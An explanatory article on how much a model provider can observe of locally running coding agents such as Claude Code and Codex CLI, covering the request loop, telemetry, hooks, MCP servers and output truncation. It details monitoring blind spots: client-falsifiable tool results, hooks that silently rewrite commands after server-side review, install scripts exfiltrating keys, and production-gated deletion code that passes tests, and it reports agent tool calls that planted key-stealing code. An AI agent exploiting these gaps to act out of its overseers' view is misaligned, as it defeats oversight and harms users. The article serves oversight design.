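# What an AI provider can see of a coding agent running on a user's computer

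## How a local coding agent works with a model on a remote server

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It searches a project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, and it continues until it has finished the task or needs to ask something. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, run on the developer's computer in a terminal, the window where a developer types commands. The model that directs them runs on the servers of the provider, the company that operates the model and answers the agent's requests.

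The agent runs on the user's computer, the model runs on a remote server, and the two exchange text. A provider trying to notice misuse, or damage the agent does by mistake, must rely mostly on that text. How much the provider can see depends on what the text contains and when it arrives.

### What runs where

The part on the user's machine is the client, also called the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages the text the model gets to work with. A tool is an action the client can perform, such as reading a file, replacing some lines in it, searching a folder or running a shell command. Shell commands matter most because, according to Anthropic, they let Claude run anything the user could run from the command line, including build tools, package managers, system utilities and scripts, within the permissions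 the user has set.

The model only produces text, so it can't directly open a file or start a process on the user's computer. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and gives the details, such as "run this command in this folder". The client carries out the call and sends back a tool result, the text that reports what the call produced.

When the agent runs locally, shell commands and file edits always happen on the user's machine, but a few other tools rely on other computers. Codex CLI can offer the model a web search that OpenAI's servers perform, and both agents can connect to outside services through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to extra tools).

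The provider may be a different company from the one that made the client. A user can point Codex CLI at any server that supports the interface it uses, and can run Claude Code on Claude models that Amazon or Google serve from their own clouds. In those cases, whoever runs the servers receives the requests.

### One turn of the agent loop

The agent loop is the cycle that connects the local agent to the remote model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes it in detail, using the small example of a user asking Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

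The client first builds a request from instructions for the model, a list of available tools and a list of input items, including the folder the agent is working in. It adds the user's message at the end. The shell tool's entry specifies that the model can supply a command, a working directory and a time limit. The client then sends the request to OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which programs query OpenAI's models.

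OpenAI's server arranges the pieces into a single prompt and converts it to tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model works on. The model generates new tokens, which the server turns back into text and streams to the client. This step, called inference, can end in a message for the user or a tool call.

In this example, the model's response ends in a tool call, which includes an identifier and an instruction to run `cat README.md` with the shell tool. That command prints the contents of the file, but it has not yet run on the user's machine. The provider knows what the model has proposed and, in this design, does nothing more until the client contacts it again.

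The client then runs the command as an ordinary process on the user's computer. This might take a few milliseconds or half an hour, and the provider's servers have no part in it. When the command finishes, the client collects the output and labels it with the identifier from the call, so that the model can match the output to the call.

The next request contains everything that was in the first one, plus the model's reasoning from the previous step, the tool call and the tool result. The reasoning is sent as a readable summary along with an encrypted block that only the server can open. The text of the README reaches the provider only with this request, so the model could not use it earlier. The model may respond with another tool call, perhaps to edit the file, and the cycle repeats.

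The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I added a diagram". Bolin points out that the agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the user's disk, rather than this message. The model writes the message to describe that work, based on the tool results it has received.

OpenAI and Anthropic define "turn" differently. OpenAI uses it for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses it for each round trip inside the loop. In its example, a user asks for the failing tests in `auth.ts` to be fixed. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and then reports success. Anthropic counts this as four turns, while OpenAI would count it as one.

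The third round trip in that example contains two tool calls, an edit and a test run. When a response contains several calls, the client decides how to schedule them. It can run read-only calls at the same time, but it runs calls that change something one after another. If the user or a permission rule blocks a call, the client sends back a rejection notice as the tool result, and the model usually tries something else. The provider always receives the text that the client put in the tool result, which is not necessarily the output of a command.

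### Why the client sends the history again

The second request repeats the whole of the first because the model has no memory of the conversation. The interface is stateless, meaning that the server answers each request from the contents of that request alone. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide describes the same arrangement for Claude Code, where the client re-sends the instructions, the project context, and all earlier messages and tool results with each request.

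This means the client has to keep the conversation history. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, so a user can close a session and resume it later. The provider therefore largely relies on the client to report accurately what came before. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the earlier assistant messages in a request don't have to come from Claude and that developers can write them themselves.

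The server can detect some changes that a client makes to the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026, returns an error if a program alters an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later point in the conversation. This check can't establish that a tool result was accurate when the client first sent it, because the server has no earlier version to compare it with.

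Even if the client reports truthfully, the conversation history records what it returned at the time, which can differ from what is on the machine now. If the user edits a file that the model has already read, the old copy stays in the conversation. Claude Code can add a note that the file has changed, but it doesn't replace the old text.

Resending everything with each request becomes more wasteful as a task gets longer. If each request adds *k* tokens, then *n* requests carry a total of *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* tokens, or *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. If a task takes 100 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the client sends about 5 million tokens to convey 100,000 tokens of material.

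Bolin concedes that the growth is quadratic but says the network traffic usually takes few resources compared with running the model. Providers reduce the model's computation with prompt caching. If the start of a new request exactly matches the start of a recent one, the server reuses the earlier computation. Any change near the beginning breaks the match, so Codex avoids editing old items where it can. For instance, when the working directory changes mid-conversation, the client appends a message with the new directory and leaves the original unchanged.

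In January, OpenAI's Responses API did offer a way to avoid this repetition. A client could send the identifier of the previous response, `previous_response_id`, and the server would supply the rest. Codex didn't use this option. Bolin says that stateless requests are simpler for whoever runs the server, and that using the identifier would have conflicted with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and responses after answering. Under ZDR, the server would have no stored conversation to look up.

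By April, OpenAI had changed this by keeping one connection open for the length of the work. The server holds the earlier items in memory while the connection is open, so the client sends only what is new. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models had become so fast that handling requests outside the model was now a noticeable part of the wait. Earlier flagship models produced about 65 tokens per second, and a new coding model was meant to exceed 1,000. Codex soon moved most of its Responses API traffic to the open connection.

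OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* guide explains that the change is compatible with ZDR because the server keeps this state only in memory, which also means the state can be lost. If that happens and the customer has storage turned off, the server returns an error and the client has to resend the full context to continue, so the client still needs its own copy of the history.

Anthropic introduced something similar in November 2026 as a beta feature called message threads. The server keeps the conversation, each later request contains only the new messages, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Requests are still stateless by default, and Anthropic describes Claude Code as resending the full conversation each time.

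The two methods differ little in what the provider can see. In both, commands run on the user's computer, and the provider first receives a tool result when the client sends the request that follows the command. The methods differ in whether the client sends that result once or repeatedly. One difference also affects oversight. Yu and Nathan mention that some of OpenAI's safety classifiers, models that judge whether a request or response falls into a prohibited category, now process only the new input instead of the full history every time.

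Both methods are limited by the context window, the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can use in one request, including its output. The limit is one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The conversation, file contents and command output all count toward it. When a session gets close to the limit, the agent replaces the long history with a shorter one, a step called compaction.

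### An example session

Suppose a developer has a JavaScript project with a failing test and asks a local agent to repair it. The model writes five tool calls, one per response, and the client carries them out in order:

1. The agent reads `package.json`, the file that lists the packages a JavaScript project depends on and the commands for building and testing it.
2. It runs `npm install`. The npm program downloads the packages and writes them into the project's folder.
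3. It runs the tests with `npm test > test.log 2>&1; tail -n 20 test.log`. The first half of this line redirects all the output, error messages included, into a file called `test.log`. The second half prints the last 20 lines of that file. The tests produce 4,000 lines.
4. It edits a source file to correct the fault.
5. It runs `npm run dev &` to start a development server, a program that serves the application on the developer's machine so that they can try it out. The `&` puts the server in the background, so the shell moves on immediately and the server keeps running.

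An experienced developer might type much the same commands. Sending long test output to a file is a sensible way to keep it from filling the context window.

The session takes six requests. The first contains the developer's message, and the model responds with a call to read `package.json`. Each of the next five returns the result of one step, and the response to the sixth is the closing message. The client sends the text of `package.json` to the provider five times if it resends the full history with each request, but only once if it uses a persistent connection.

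The developer's machine now has a folder of newly downloaded packages, a 4,000-line log, a changed source file and a server that is still running after the agent has reported that the task is done. How much does the provider learn about these five steps, and when?

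## What the provider receives from the client

The second request of the example session, which sends back the text of `package.json`, is worth examining because it contains both a tool call and a tool result.

### The contents of a request

Here is a shortened version of that second request in the format Codex uses, with invented values. It leaves out the model's reasoning and all but one of the tools.

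```json
{
  "instructions": "You are a coding agent working on a user's computer...",
  "tools": [
    {"type": "function", "name": "shell",
     "description": "Runs a shell command and returns its output..."}
  ],
  "input": [
    {"type": "message", "role": "developer",
     "content": "Commands may write only inside /Users/dana/shop. Ask before using the network..."},
    {"type": "message", "role": "user",
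     "content": "Project instructions: use npm. Run the tests before you finish..."},
    {"type": "message", "role": "user",
     "content": "Working directory: /Users/dana/shop. Shell: zsh."},
    {"type": "message", "role": "user",
     "content": "One of the tests is failing. Please fix it."},
    {"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_01", "name": "shell",
     "arguments": "{\"command\":\"cat package.json\",\"workdir\":\"/Users/dana/shop\"}"},
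    {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_01",
     "output": "{ \"name\": \"shop\", \"scripts\": { \"test\": \"jest\", ..."}
  ]
}
```

The `instructions` field contains directions for the model on how to work as a coding agent. Bolin explains that the client comes with a version of this text for each model, and that a user can substitute their own file. OpenAI's server writes only the system message, which is a separate part of the prompt. The client sets both the instructions and the tools, so OpenAI can read them but can't assume they are the ones it published.

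The `tools` field lists the tools the model can ask to use. It includes tools that come through MCP, so it also shows which outside services the user has connected. In Bolin's example, one entry is a weather service from the user's own configuration. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code by default sends only the names of MCP tools at first, then adds a tool's full definition when a task needs it. The provider has to trust that a tool does what its name and description suggest.

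The first item in `input` describes the sandbox, which controls which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. Codex also lists the folders commands can write to and tells the model when to ask the user for permission. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. MCP tools run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. If the user changes the sandbox settings during a session, the client appends a new message, so the provider can see the change. The restrictions take effect on the user's machine, and the provider has only the client's description of them.

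The path of the working directory can reveal the user's account name and the name of a project, as in Bolin's example, `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`. Claude Code also sends the operating system and its version and, if the project uses Git (a program that keeps a project's version history), the current branch, recent commits and the Git status. That status normally names files with uncommitted changes, so the provider can learn that a file exists before the agent opens it. Anthropic doesn't say how many commits Claude Code sends, but a blog post, *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* (2026), reports that it sends the last five.

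Project instruction files are notes that developers write for the agent, such as build commands and coding conventions. Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` from the project and another from the user's home folder, and Anthropic says `AGENTS.md` files can take their place. It also loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB of a memory file where Claude has noted what it learned in previous sessions. A new session can therefore send information from an old one to the provider before the user has typed anything.

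The user's own message comes next. In Codex's format, the project instructions and the working directory also have the role `user`, so this label doesn't mean that a person typed the text. In Claude Code, users can run a shell command themselves by typing `!` in front of it, and the command and its output become part of their next message. These are the only shell commands in the conversation that the model didn't write, and the provider first learns of them after they have run.

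The user doesn't type most of what the provider receives. In a simulated session from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to fix a login bug. The request has 45 tokens of user text and about 7,850 tokens that load automatically, including 4,200 of system prompt and 1,800 of project instructions. Claude then reads a source file of 2,400 tokens. The provider receives the file's full text, while the user's terminal shows only a one-line notice that Claude read it.

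Claude Code also sends some information in the request's headers, the labelled fields sent with a web request. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists identifiers for the session and for any subagent (a second agent that the first one started). On direct connections to Anthropic, recent versions also send the kind of request and how long the preceding tool calls ran, excluding any wait for the user's permission. After one shell command and one file read, the timing header might be `Bash=742;Read=9`, in milliseconds. Anthropic says the headers carrying these details never contain prompt text or file contents.

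### Tool calls and tool results

The last two items in the example request, the call and its output, share an identifier and look very similar, but the provider has much more reason to trust the call than the output.

OpenAI's model wrote `cat package.json` on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI had the exact text before the client did. The same is true of the other four steps of the session. For example, the provider has the full text of `npm install` before the client can download anything, and the corrected lines of source code before they reach the developer's disk. The provider also has the model's reasoning, while Anthropic returns at most a summary of it, so at this stage the provider has more information than the person whose computer is about to run the command.

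After that, the provider depends on the client to report the result. The client fills in the `output` field with text, normally whatever the command printed. Nothing in the request proves that the command ran, or that it ran in the folder named in the call. The identifier only links the text to its call. Codex CLI is open source, so a user could change it to return any text, and developers can also write their own client for the same interface.

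The report can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the client. Suppose a fault in the project's test script makes it print "all tests passed" without running any tests. The client would pass this on accurately, and the provider would receive a false statement about the project. The provider couldn't rerun the tests to check, because the project is on the developer's machine.

The extra data in the request doesn't solve this. A running time of 40 seconds for `npm install` is more plausible than 4 milliseconds, but the client measures that time and could report any number. The check for altered conversation history doesn't solve it either. Anthropic built that check to make distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output) harder.

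For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its public API for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and then grouped similar calls. One group, agents trading cryptocurrency for profit on their own, averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic says it cannot determine whether the trades Claude orders are executed. An agent connected to a simulated exchange can produce the same tool calls as one connected to a real exchange, and the simulation can return a convincing receipt.

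The same difficulty arose with the most alarming group, which had an average risk of 6.0. Its calls planted hidden code to steal API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to a service. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were deliberate tests of the model. If so, a monitor that treated every such call as a crime would have raised many false alarms, while assuming they were all tests would have meant missing any real theft.

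This also affects the study's more reassuring figures. Anthropic reports that 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude judged this from the text around each call, and Anthropic warns that an agent that seems to act alone may have a person reviewing its work later, out of view. The sample came from customers' own agents, and Anthropic knows less about these than about Claude Code. It can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but the tool results still come from a client on someone else's computer.

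A provider has first-hand knowledge when a tool runs on its own servers, as OpenAI's web search does. None of the five steps in the example session uses such a tool.

### Auxiliary requests

The client also sends model requests outside the main conversation to generate a session title, briefly summarise what the agent is doing, or decide whether a proposed command may run. Anthropic labels these requests `auxiliary` in the headers and gives session titles, classifiers and summaries as examples, but doesn't list what each one contains.

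The best account of that detail is Rakutko's independent analysis, *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions*. Rakutko, a head of analytics who builds tracking systems, describes decompiling the program and comparing it with source code that Anthropic had accidentally published. He counted 40 types of background request, most of them to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. His list covers one version of a program that changes often, so it's a better guide to the kinds of request than to their current number.

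Most of these requests disclose little that the provider wouldn't have anyway. For the test command in step 3, Claude Code may send the small model the full command line, which the main model has just written, and ask for the command's prefix, the opening words that identify its type. To generate a title, the client sends the user's prompt again. A summary for the status bar uses up to 300 characters of a tool's input and output.

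Web pages reveal more to the provider. Rakutko found that when the agent fetches a page, the client sends up to 100,000 characters of it to the small model. The provider therefore receives much of the page's text in this auxiliary request, even if only a short extract ends up in the main conversation. An investigator who had only the main conversation could miss an instruction hidden in the page.

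Some features can also resend material from past sessions. Rakutko lists a background process that reads past transcripts to update Claude's memory, and the `/insights` command, which has the model analyse several sessions at once. The finished `/insights` analysis stays on the user's machine, he reports, but the client still has to send the transcripts to the model first.

Auxiliary requests are ordinary model requests, so they go to whichever service the user has chosen for the model. According to Rakutko, users can't switch them off without losing the features that depend on them.

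### Metrics, error reports and uploads

Claude Code also sends information in several ways that don't involve a request to a model. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives the defaults as of June 2026. They depend on whether the client connects to Anthropic directly or reaches Claude through a cloud company's service (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry).

| Channel | Direct connection to Anthropic | Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry | Setting that turns it off |
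|---|---|---|---|
| Operational metrics | On | Off | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
| Error reports | On | Off | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` |
| Uploads with `/feedback` | Available | Off; the client saves the report locally | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` |
| Session ratings | On | On | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` |
| Hostname check before a web fetch | On | On | `skipWebFetchPreflight` |

One more setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, turns off everything in the table except the hostname check.

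Operational metrics cover speed, reliability and patterns of use. Anthropic says they include no code or file paths, but it doesn't list the individual events. Rakutko found 838 event types in the program. For each tool call, the client sends the tool's name, how long the call took and the size of its result. For shell commands, it also sends the first word as typed, which is `npm` in steps 2, 3 and 5 of the example. When the agent reads or edits a file, the client sends hashes of the file's path and contents. A hash is a short code computed from text, and the same text always gives the same code. Anthropic could therefore tell that the agent had returned to the same file without learning its name.

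One of Rakutko's examples seems to conflict with Anthropic's description. He says that when the command is `./deploy-prod.sh`, the client sends its first word, the path of a script, unaltered. He may have examined a different version of the client from the one Anthropic documents. His list of outside services includes the monitoring company Datadog, for example, while Anthropic names Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. If he is right, the metrics would give Anthropic a rough outline of a session without its content. They also come from the same client as the tool results, so a user who modified the client could falsify both.

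The hostname check happens just before the agent fetches a web page. The client sends the site's hostname, such as `example.com`, to Anthropic, which compares it with a blocklist. The client doesn't send the rest of the address or anything from the page, and it caches the result for five minutes. The check goes straight to Anthropic even if a company routes all its model requests through its own server. It covers only the agent's web-fetching tool, so `npm install` in step 2 downloads its packages without it.

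Feedback uploads can contain much more, but the user decides whether to send them. The `/feedback` command sends Anthropic a copy of the conversation, including code. By default this covers the current session, but the user can add other sessions on the same project from the past 24 hours or seven days. On the cloud services, the client instead saves the report to a folder on the user's machine, and the report stays there until the user passes it on.

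Claude Code also sometimes prompts the user to rate how the session is going, and the response records only that rating. A second prompt may follow, requesting permission for Anthropic to look at the transcript. If the user selects "Yes", the client uploads the conversation, any subagent transcripts and the raw session log from the disk. It removes text that looks like a known type of key or token, but leaves source code and file contents as they are. Customers with zero data retention never see the second prompt.

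These uploads can fill gaps in what the provider learns from model requests, particularly when they include the local log. They probably won't help much against deliberate misuse, since someone using the agent to break into a company's network can decline to share the transcript.

Users can connect services such as Gmail and Slack through their Claude account. Rakutko also found that calls to these connectors, and their results, pass through an Anthropic server, a route that Anthropic's *Data usage* page doesn't cover. Anthropic can therefore compare the result the client reports with the one that passed through its server. Other MCP connections go directly from the user's machine to the service.

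Turning off the metrics doesn't stop the model requests. On Google Cloud, these requests go to Google. Anthropic describes Microsoft Foundry as a service that Anthropic operates on Microsoft's cloud, and says that Foundry requests go to Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer who uses Claude Code through Foundry may therefore send Anthropic no metrics but still send it every prompt and tool result.

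The defaults above are also specific to Claude Code. When a customer configures Claude Desktop, Anthropic's graphical application, to use one of the same three cloud services, it sends conversation content only to that service. But according to Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*, it sends crash reports and product analytics to Anthropic unless someone turns them off.

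## Actions and effects that never enter a request

Even with metrics and uploads, a provider learns about a session mostly from model requests, and a lot happens on the user's machine without appearing in one. A command can have effects that don't show up in its output. Programs can run without any tool call from the model. Files can change after the agent has read them, and code can run long after the session ends.

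The provider won't find out about these actions and effects even if every tool result is true and the client sends everything it has, unaltered.

### Effects a command doesn't report

A side effect is a change that a command makes to files, processes, accounts or remote systems, whether or not the change appears in the command's output. Step 2 of the example session, `npm install`, has many side effects.

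The provider has the command and, from step 1, the names of the packages that the project depends on directly. But those packages depend on others, and npm works out the full list on the user's machine. It then downloads each package from the registry (the server that distributes the packages) and unpacks it into a folder called `node_modules`. Even a small project can end up with hundreds of packages and many thousands of files.

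A package can also include install scripts, which npm runs on the user's computer during installation if its settings allow. Many have ordinary purposes, such as compiling part of the package for the computer's processor. But without a sandbox, an install script can do anything the user's account can do, including reading the user's keys and sending them to a server. npm normally hides what these scripts print unless one fails.

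When the installation finishes, the tool result may be a single line:

```
added 412 packages, and audited 413 packages in 9s
```

This line is true, but it would be the same whether an install script had compiled an image library or stolen the keys. A sandbox can limit the possible effects, but the provider doesn't get a list of the ones it allowed.

A single tool call can run a script that performs many operations. For example, a command to run `./release.sh` might run the tests, upload a new version of the package and delete the old build files. If the model wrote the script earlier in the session, or the agent has read it, the provider has its full text. Otherwise the provider has only the filename. Even the full text doesn't always show what the script did, because a script that deletes every file in a folder doesn't list the files that were there.

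Some commands print nothing when they succeed. With `rm -f`, for example, the tool result looks the same whether it deleted one file or ten thousand.

In some modes, Claude Code can partly track file changes by recording which files a shell command changed in a Git repository. It passes the list to hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically. Anthropic describes the list as best effort. It can miss a change or include one that another program made at the same time, and it leaves out background commands and files that Git ignores. Most JavaScript projects tell Git to ignore `node_modules`, so for `npm install` the list would omit nearly everything that npm wrote. The list also covers only the repository, and an install script that stole keys would probably look for them elsewhere.

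### Activity outside the agent loop

While the agent works, the developer can edit files in another window, install a program or switch Git branches. None of this produces a tool call. If the agent later finds a file missing, the provider may be unable to tell whether the developer deleted it or one of the agent's own commands did.

Step 5 starts a development server that keeps running after the tool call ends. The provider sees `npm run dev &` and a tool result that may contain a few startup messages or nothing. The server then answers requests from the developer's browser and perhaps writes to a database. Many such servers reload the source code whenever a file changes, so this one could run code that the developer wrote by hand after the agent had finished.

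Whether the provider can see scheduled work depends on which program schedules it. Claude Code's own timed wakeups resume a waiting session, and the client then sends the model a new request. The agent could instead add a nightly job to cron, the scheduler on Unix-like operating systems. The provider would see the command that created the job but nothing from its nightly runs.

Git can also run scripts, called hooks, at certain points, such as just before it records a commit. If the agent runs `git commit`, the hooks' effects are further side effects of that command, although the tool result may include some of what they print. When the developer commits from another window, the same hooks run and the provider receives nothing.

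### Hooks that change a command before it runs

The hooks in Claude Code and Codex work similarly, but they run at points in the agent loop. One kind can change a tool call after the model has written it.

In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook runs after Claude has written a tool call and before the client carries it out. The client gives the hook the details of the call. The hook can then let the call proceed, block it, or return new arguments in a field called `updatedInput`, which replace the ones that Claude wrote. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the same field for Codex, where it works for shell commands, file edits and MCP calls. If the model had written `npm test`, a Codex hook could return this:

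```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "allow",
    "updatedInput": {"command": "npm test -- --coverage"}
  }
}
```

Codex would then run the tests and also measure how much of the code they cover, which the model hadn't asked for. The hook could also return an unrelated command. The provider has the exact text of the command its model wrote, but on a machine with hooks, a different command may have run.

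People already use hooks this way. RTK's *Claude Code Hooks* describes a published hook that rewrites shell commands and gives the agent no indication that RTK is involved. If the hook fails, for example because a program is missing, it exits silently. But RTK's installer adds a ten-line file to the user's `CLAUDE.md` instructions, which Claude Code sends to the model. This could show the provider that RTK is installed, but not what it did to a particular command.

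Clients differ in what a hook can rewrite. OpenAI warns in its May 2026 documentation that Codex hooks catch only simple shell calls and miss some that go through a newer mechanism. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a narrower gap in a July 2026 version. According to a bug report on its forum, *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, Cursor ran the hook's version of a shell command but ignored the hook's version of a file's contents. A reply confirmed the fault.

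Hooks that rewrite tool calls also complicate checks on the provider's side. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves tool calls instead of the user. Anthropic says its server reviews the input Claude wrote, not the input a hook returned, so Claude Code can reject a call that a hook has changed. Claude may then issue the changed version itself so that the server can review it. If Claude repeats that version exactly, the client ignores any further rewriting.

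However, in terminal and VS Code sessions that connect directly to Anthropic, a command hook from the user's settings or from a plugin can usually change shell commands and file edits without triggering this rejection. Anthropic doesn't explain who, if anyone, reviews the changed version.

A hook can also change what a command does without changing its text. When a session starts, a hook can write lines to a special file, which Claude Code runs before each shell command. One of those lines could define the environment variable that sets which registry npm uses. The model would still write `npm install` and the shell would still run it, but the packages would come from a different server.

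### Hooks that run at other times

Other hooks run after a tool call, and Anthropic's example is formatting files after edits. If a formatter runs after step 4, the file on disk may differ in spacing and line breaks from the text the model wrote. That difference is normally harmless, but a hook can run any command with the user's full permissions. Anthropic's suggestions for background hooks include test suites and deployments. If a developer's hook deploys the application after every edit, the provider might see only the edits.

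By default, most of what a hook prints goes to a debug log on the user's machine. A hook can also add text to the conversation or replace the output of a tool call before Claude receives it. Anthropic recommends replacing output for redaction, for example when a company doesn't want its secrets to leave the machine. The replacement doesn't change anything the command has already done.

A hook can also intercept the user's prompt. If the hook blocks it, the text never reaches Claude, although it can remain in files on the user's machine. Another kind of hook runs when the session ends, so there may be no later request that could include what it did.

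Some hooks do contact the provider, through ordinary model requests. Claude Code can send the details of an event to a Claude model and ask whether to allow an action, or start a subagent that investigates for up to 50 turns before deciding. Other hooks send the details to a web server the user has chosen, so an outside company's record of a tool call could include information the provider never received.

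*Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026) reports that the August release of Codex CLI added background hooks and hooks that call MCP tools. The MCP tool hooks let the client call a tool when the model hasn't asked for it. A provider that counted only the tool calls its model wrote would miss these calls.

The user may not have written the hooks on their machine. A project can include hooks in its settings files, so anyone who downloads the project gets them. In an interactive session, Claude Code runs these hooks only after the user accepts a prompt to trust the folder. In non-interactive mode, which people use for automation, it treats the folder as trusted and runs them. Codex requires the user to review each hook and skips any that have changed since that review, unless the user turns this requirement off.

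### What MCP servers do internally

An MCP server is a separate program that supplies tools to the agent. The provider receives the arguments of each call and the result, but it doesn't see which files the server opened, which other services it contacted or what it stored.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how much this could hide. The researchers examined 100 repositories of MCP software and recovered descriptions of 1,127 tools from 71 of them. They classed the declared capabilities of 886 tools (79%) as security-sensitive. This figure reflects the capabilities declared for the tools, not behaviour the researchers observed.

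They also ran some of the servers with unique strings planted in environment variables, files and tool arguments, then searched for those strings in the text that would go back to the model. Of the 33 repositories they tested this way, 12 returned at least one planted string. Some of these matches may have been harmless, since a tool can repeat an argument it has just received. But where the string came from a file or an environment variable, a real session might have sent the provider private data that the user never meant to share.

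This test detects only information returned in the result. If a server read a planted file and sent its contents to another computer but left them out of the result, the search would find no match. Tan and colleagues therefore record evidence of network connections separately. They also argue that a monitor placed between the client and an MCP server can miss behaviour inside the server's process. The provider sees less than such a monitor because it is further from the server.

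An MCP server can also ask the user for something during a task, such as a project key or a browser login. Claude Code shows the request in a dialog and sends the answer to the server. The provider would learn about this exchange only if the server's result mentioned it.

### Changes that come later

If a file changes after the agent has read it, the conversation still contains the old text. A single action can make many of these copies outdated. If the developer switches to another Git branch after step 1, for example, Git may replace `package.json` and dozens of other files. The agent might discover this by accident, because Claude Code's edit tool replaces a piece of existing text and would fail if that text were gone.

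The client can detect some of these changes. A user can name files for Claude Code to watch, and it runs a hook whenever Claude, a script or an unrelated program changes one of them. In Anthropic's example, the hook corrects the line endings in `data.csv`. All of this happens on the user's machine, and neither the original change nor the correction has to appear in the conversation.

Code that acts only after deployment is a different problem, because the provider may have its full text from the beginning. Suppose the edit in step 4 included these lines:

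```js
if (process.env.NODE_ENV === "production") {
  await removeExpiredAccounts();
}
```

The condition checks whether the program is running on the live system. Jest, the testing program in the example project, normally sets `NODE_ENV` to `test`, so tests would skip the second line and could all pass. A week later, the developer might deploy the application to a company server, where the code would delete accounts from a real database.

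Before the edit reached the developer's disk, the provider could have noticed that the code deletes accounts. It couldn't have known whether anyone would deploy the code, how many accounts would count as expired, or whether the developer would remove the lines first. Reading the code in advance is more useful here than waiting for a result, because the provider will probably never receive one.

### The example session, step by step

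The table below assumes no hook changes the calls. The last column lists what the provider won't learn unless the agent checks it later.

| Step | Known before execution | Learned afterwards | Never learned without a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read `package.json` | Which file the agent will read | The file's text at that moment | Any later change to the file |
| 2. `npm install` | The command and the names of the direct dependencies | npm's summary, such as the number of packages added | The full list of packages, what install scripts did and which servers they contacted |
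| 3. Run the tests and print the end of the log | The command and, from `package.json`, that it starts Jest | The last 20 lines of `test.log` | The other 3,980 lines, and any files or services the tests changed |
| 4. Edit a source file | The exact replacement text | Confirmation that the client made the edit | Later changes by a formatter or the developer, and what the code does once deployed |
| 5. `npm run dev &` | The command and, from `package.json`, what `dev` starts | A few startup messages, or nothing | What the server does and when it stops |

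A few more commands would fill in some of the last column. `git status --porcelain` lists files that have changed since the last commit, including new files that `git diff` omits. In the example, it would list the edited source file and probably `test.log`. `git diff` would show how the source file's text differs from the last commit, including any changes a formatter made. `npm ls --all` would list the installed packages and their versions, and `ps` would show whether the development server was still running. The agent could also read the rest of `test.log`.

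These commands show the machine's state when they run, so they work best for things that leave a lasting trace. They can't list a network connection that closed ten minutes ago or show that an install script read a private key. They often don't show who made a change either, because `git status` lists the developer's edits alongside the agent's. An install script that has tampered with the machine may also have tampered with the `git` program.

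Researchers can get a fuller picture by recording file changes as well as requests. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a test system that gives each run a new temporary folder. It saves the exact request sent to the provider and, separately, a record of the files that changed in the folder. Comparing the two would show which file changes the request didn't include. In an ordinary session, the provider has only the request.

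A provider also can't run `git status` on a developer's computer by itself. The model has to write the command, the client has to run it, and the session has to last until the client returns the output. In the example, the session ends with a closing message while the development server is still running. Nothing prompts the client to send another request unless the developer asks for something else.

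## How command output is cut or filtered before it is sent

In step 3 of the example session, the tests print 4,000 lines and the provider receives the last 20. The model's own command, not the client, cut the output and left the rest in `test.log` on the developer's disk.

Command output can lose text at several points before the client sends it in a request. An option such as `-q` (quiet) makes a program print less. The shell can write what the program prints to a file, pass it through a filter, or discard it. The client collects what remains and cuts it if it is too long, and hooks or other programs may edit it. Compaction, by contrast, drops text the client has already sent.

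### Size limits in Claude Code and Codex CLI

Both clients automatically cut long output, a step called truncation. Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives the rules for Claude Code. The rules for Codex CLI are split between OpenAI's documentation and the program's public source code.

| Client and result | Size limit | What the client sends above the limit | Full text saved for the model to open | Setting that changes the limit |
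|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command succeeded | About 30,000 characters | A file path and a short preview from the start | Yes, up to 64 MiB | `bashOutputMaxChars`, up to 128,000 |
| Claude Code, command failed | About 10,000 characters | The start and the end | No | None documented |
| Codex CLI | Depends on the model | The start and the end, with the number of missing tokens | No | `tool_output_token_limit` |

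Claude Code decides whether a command failed mainly by checking its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Zero means success. Claude Code makes exceptions for commands such as `grep`, which returns 1 when it finds no match, and `diff`, which returns 1 when it finds a difference.

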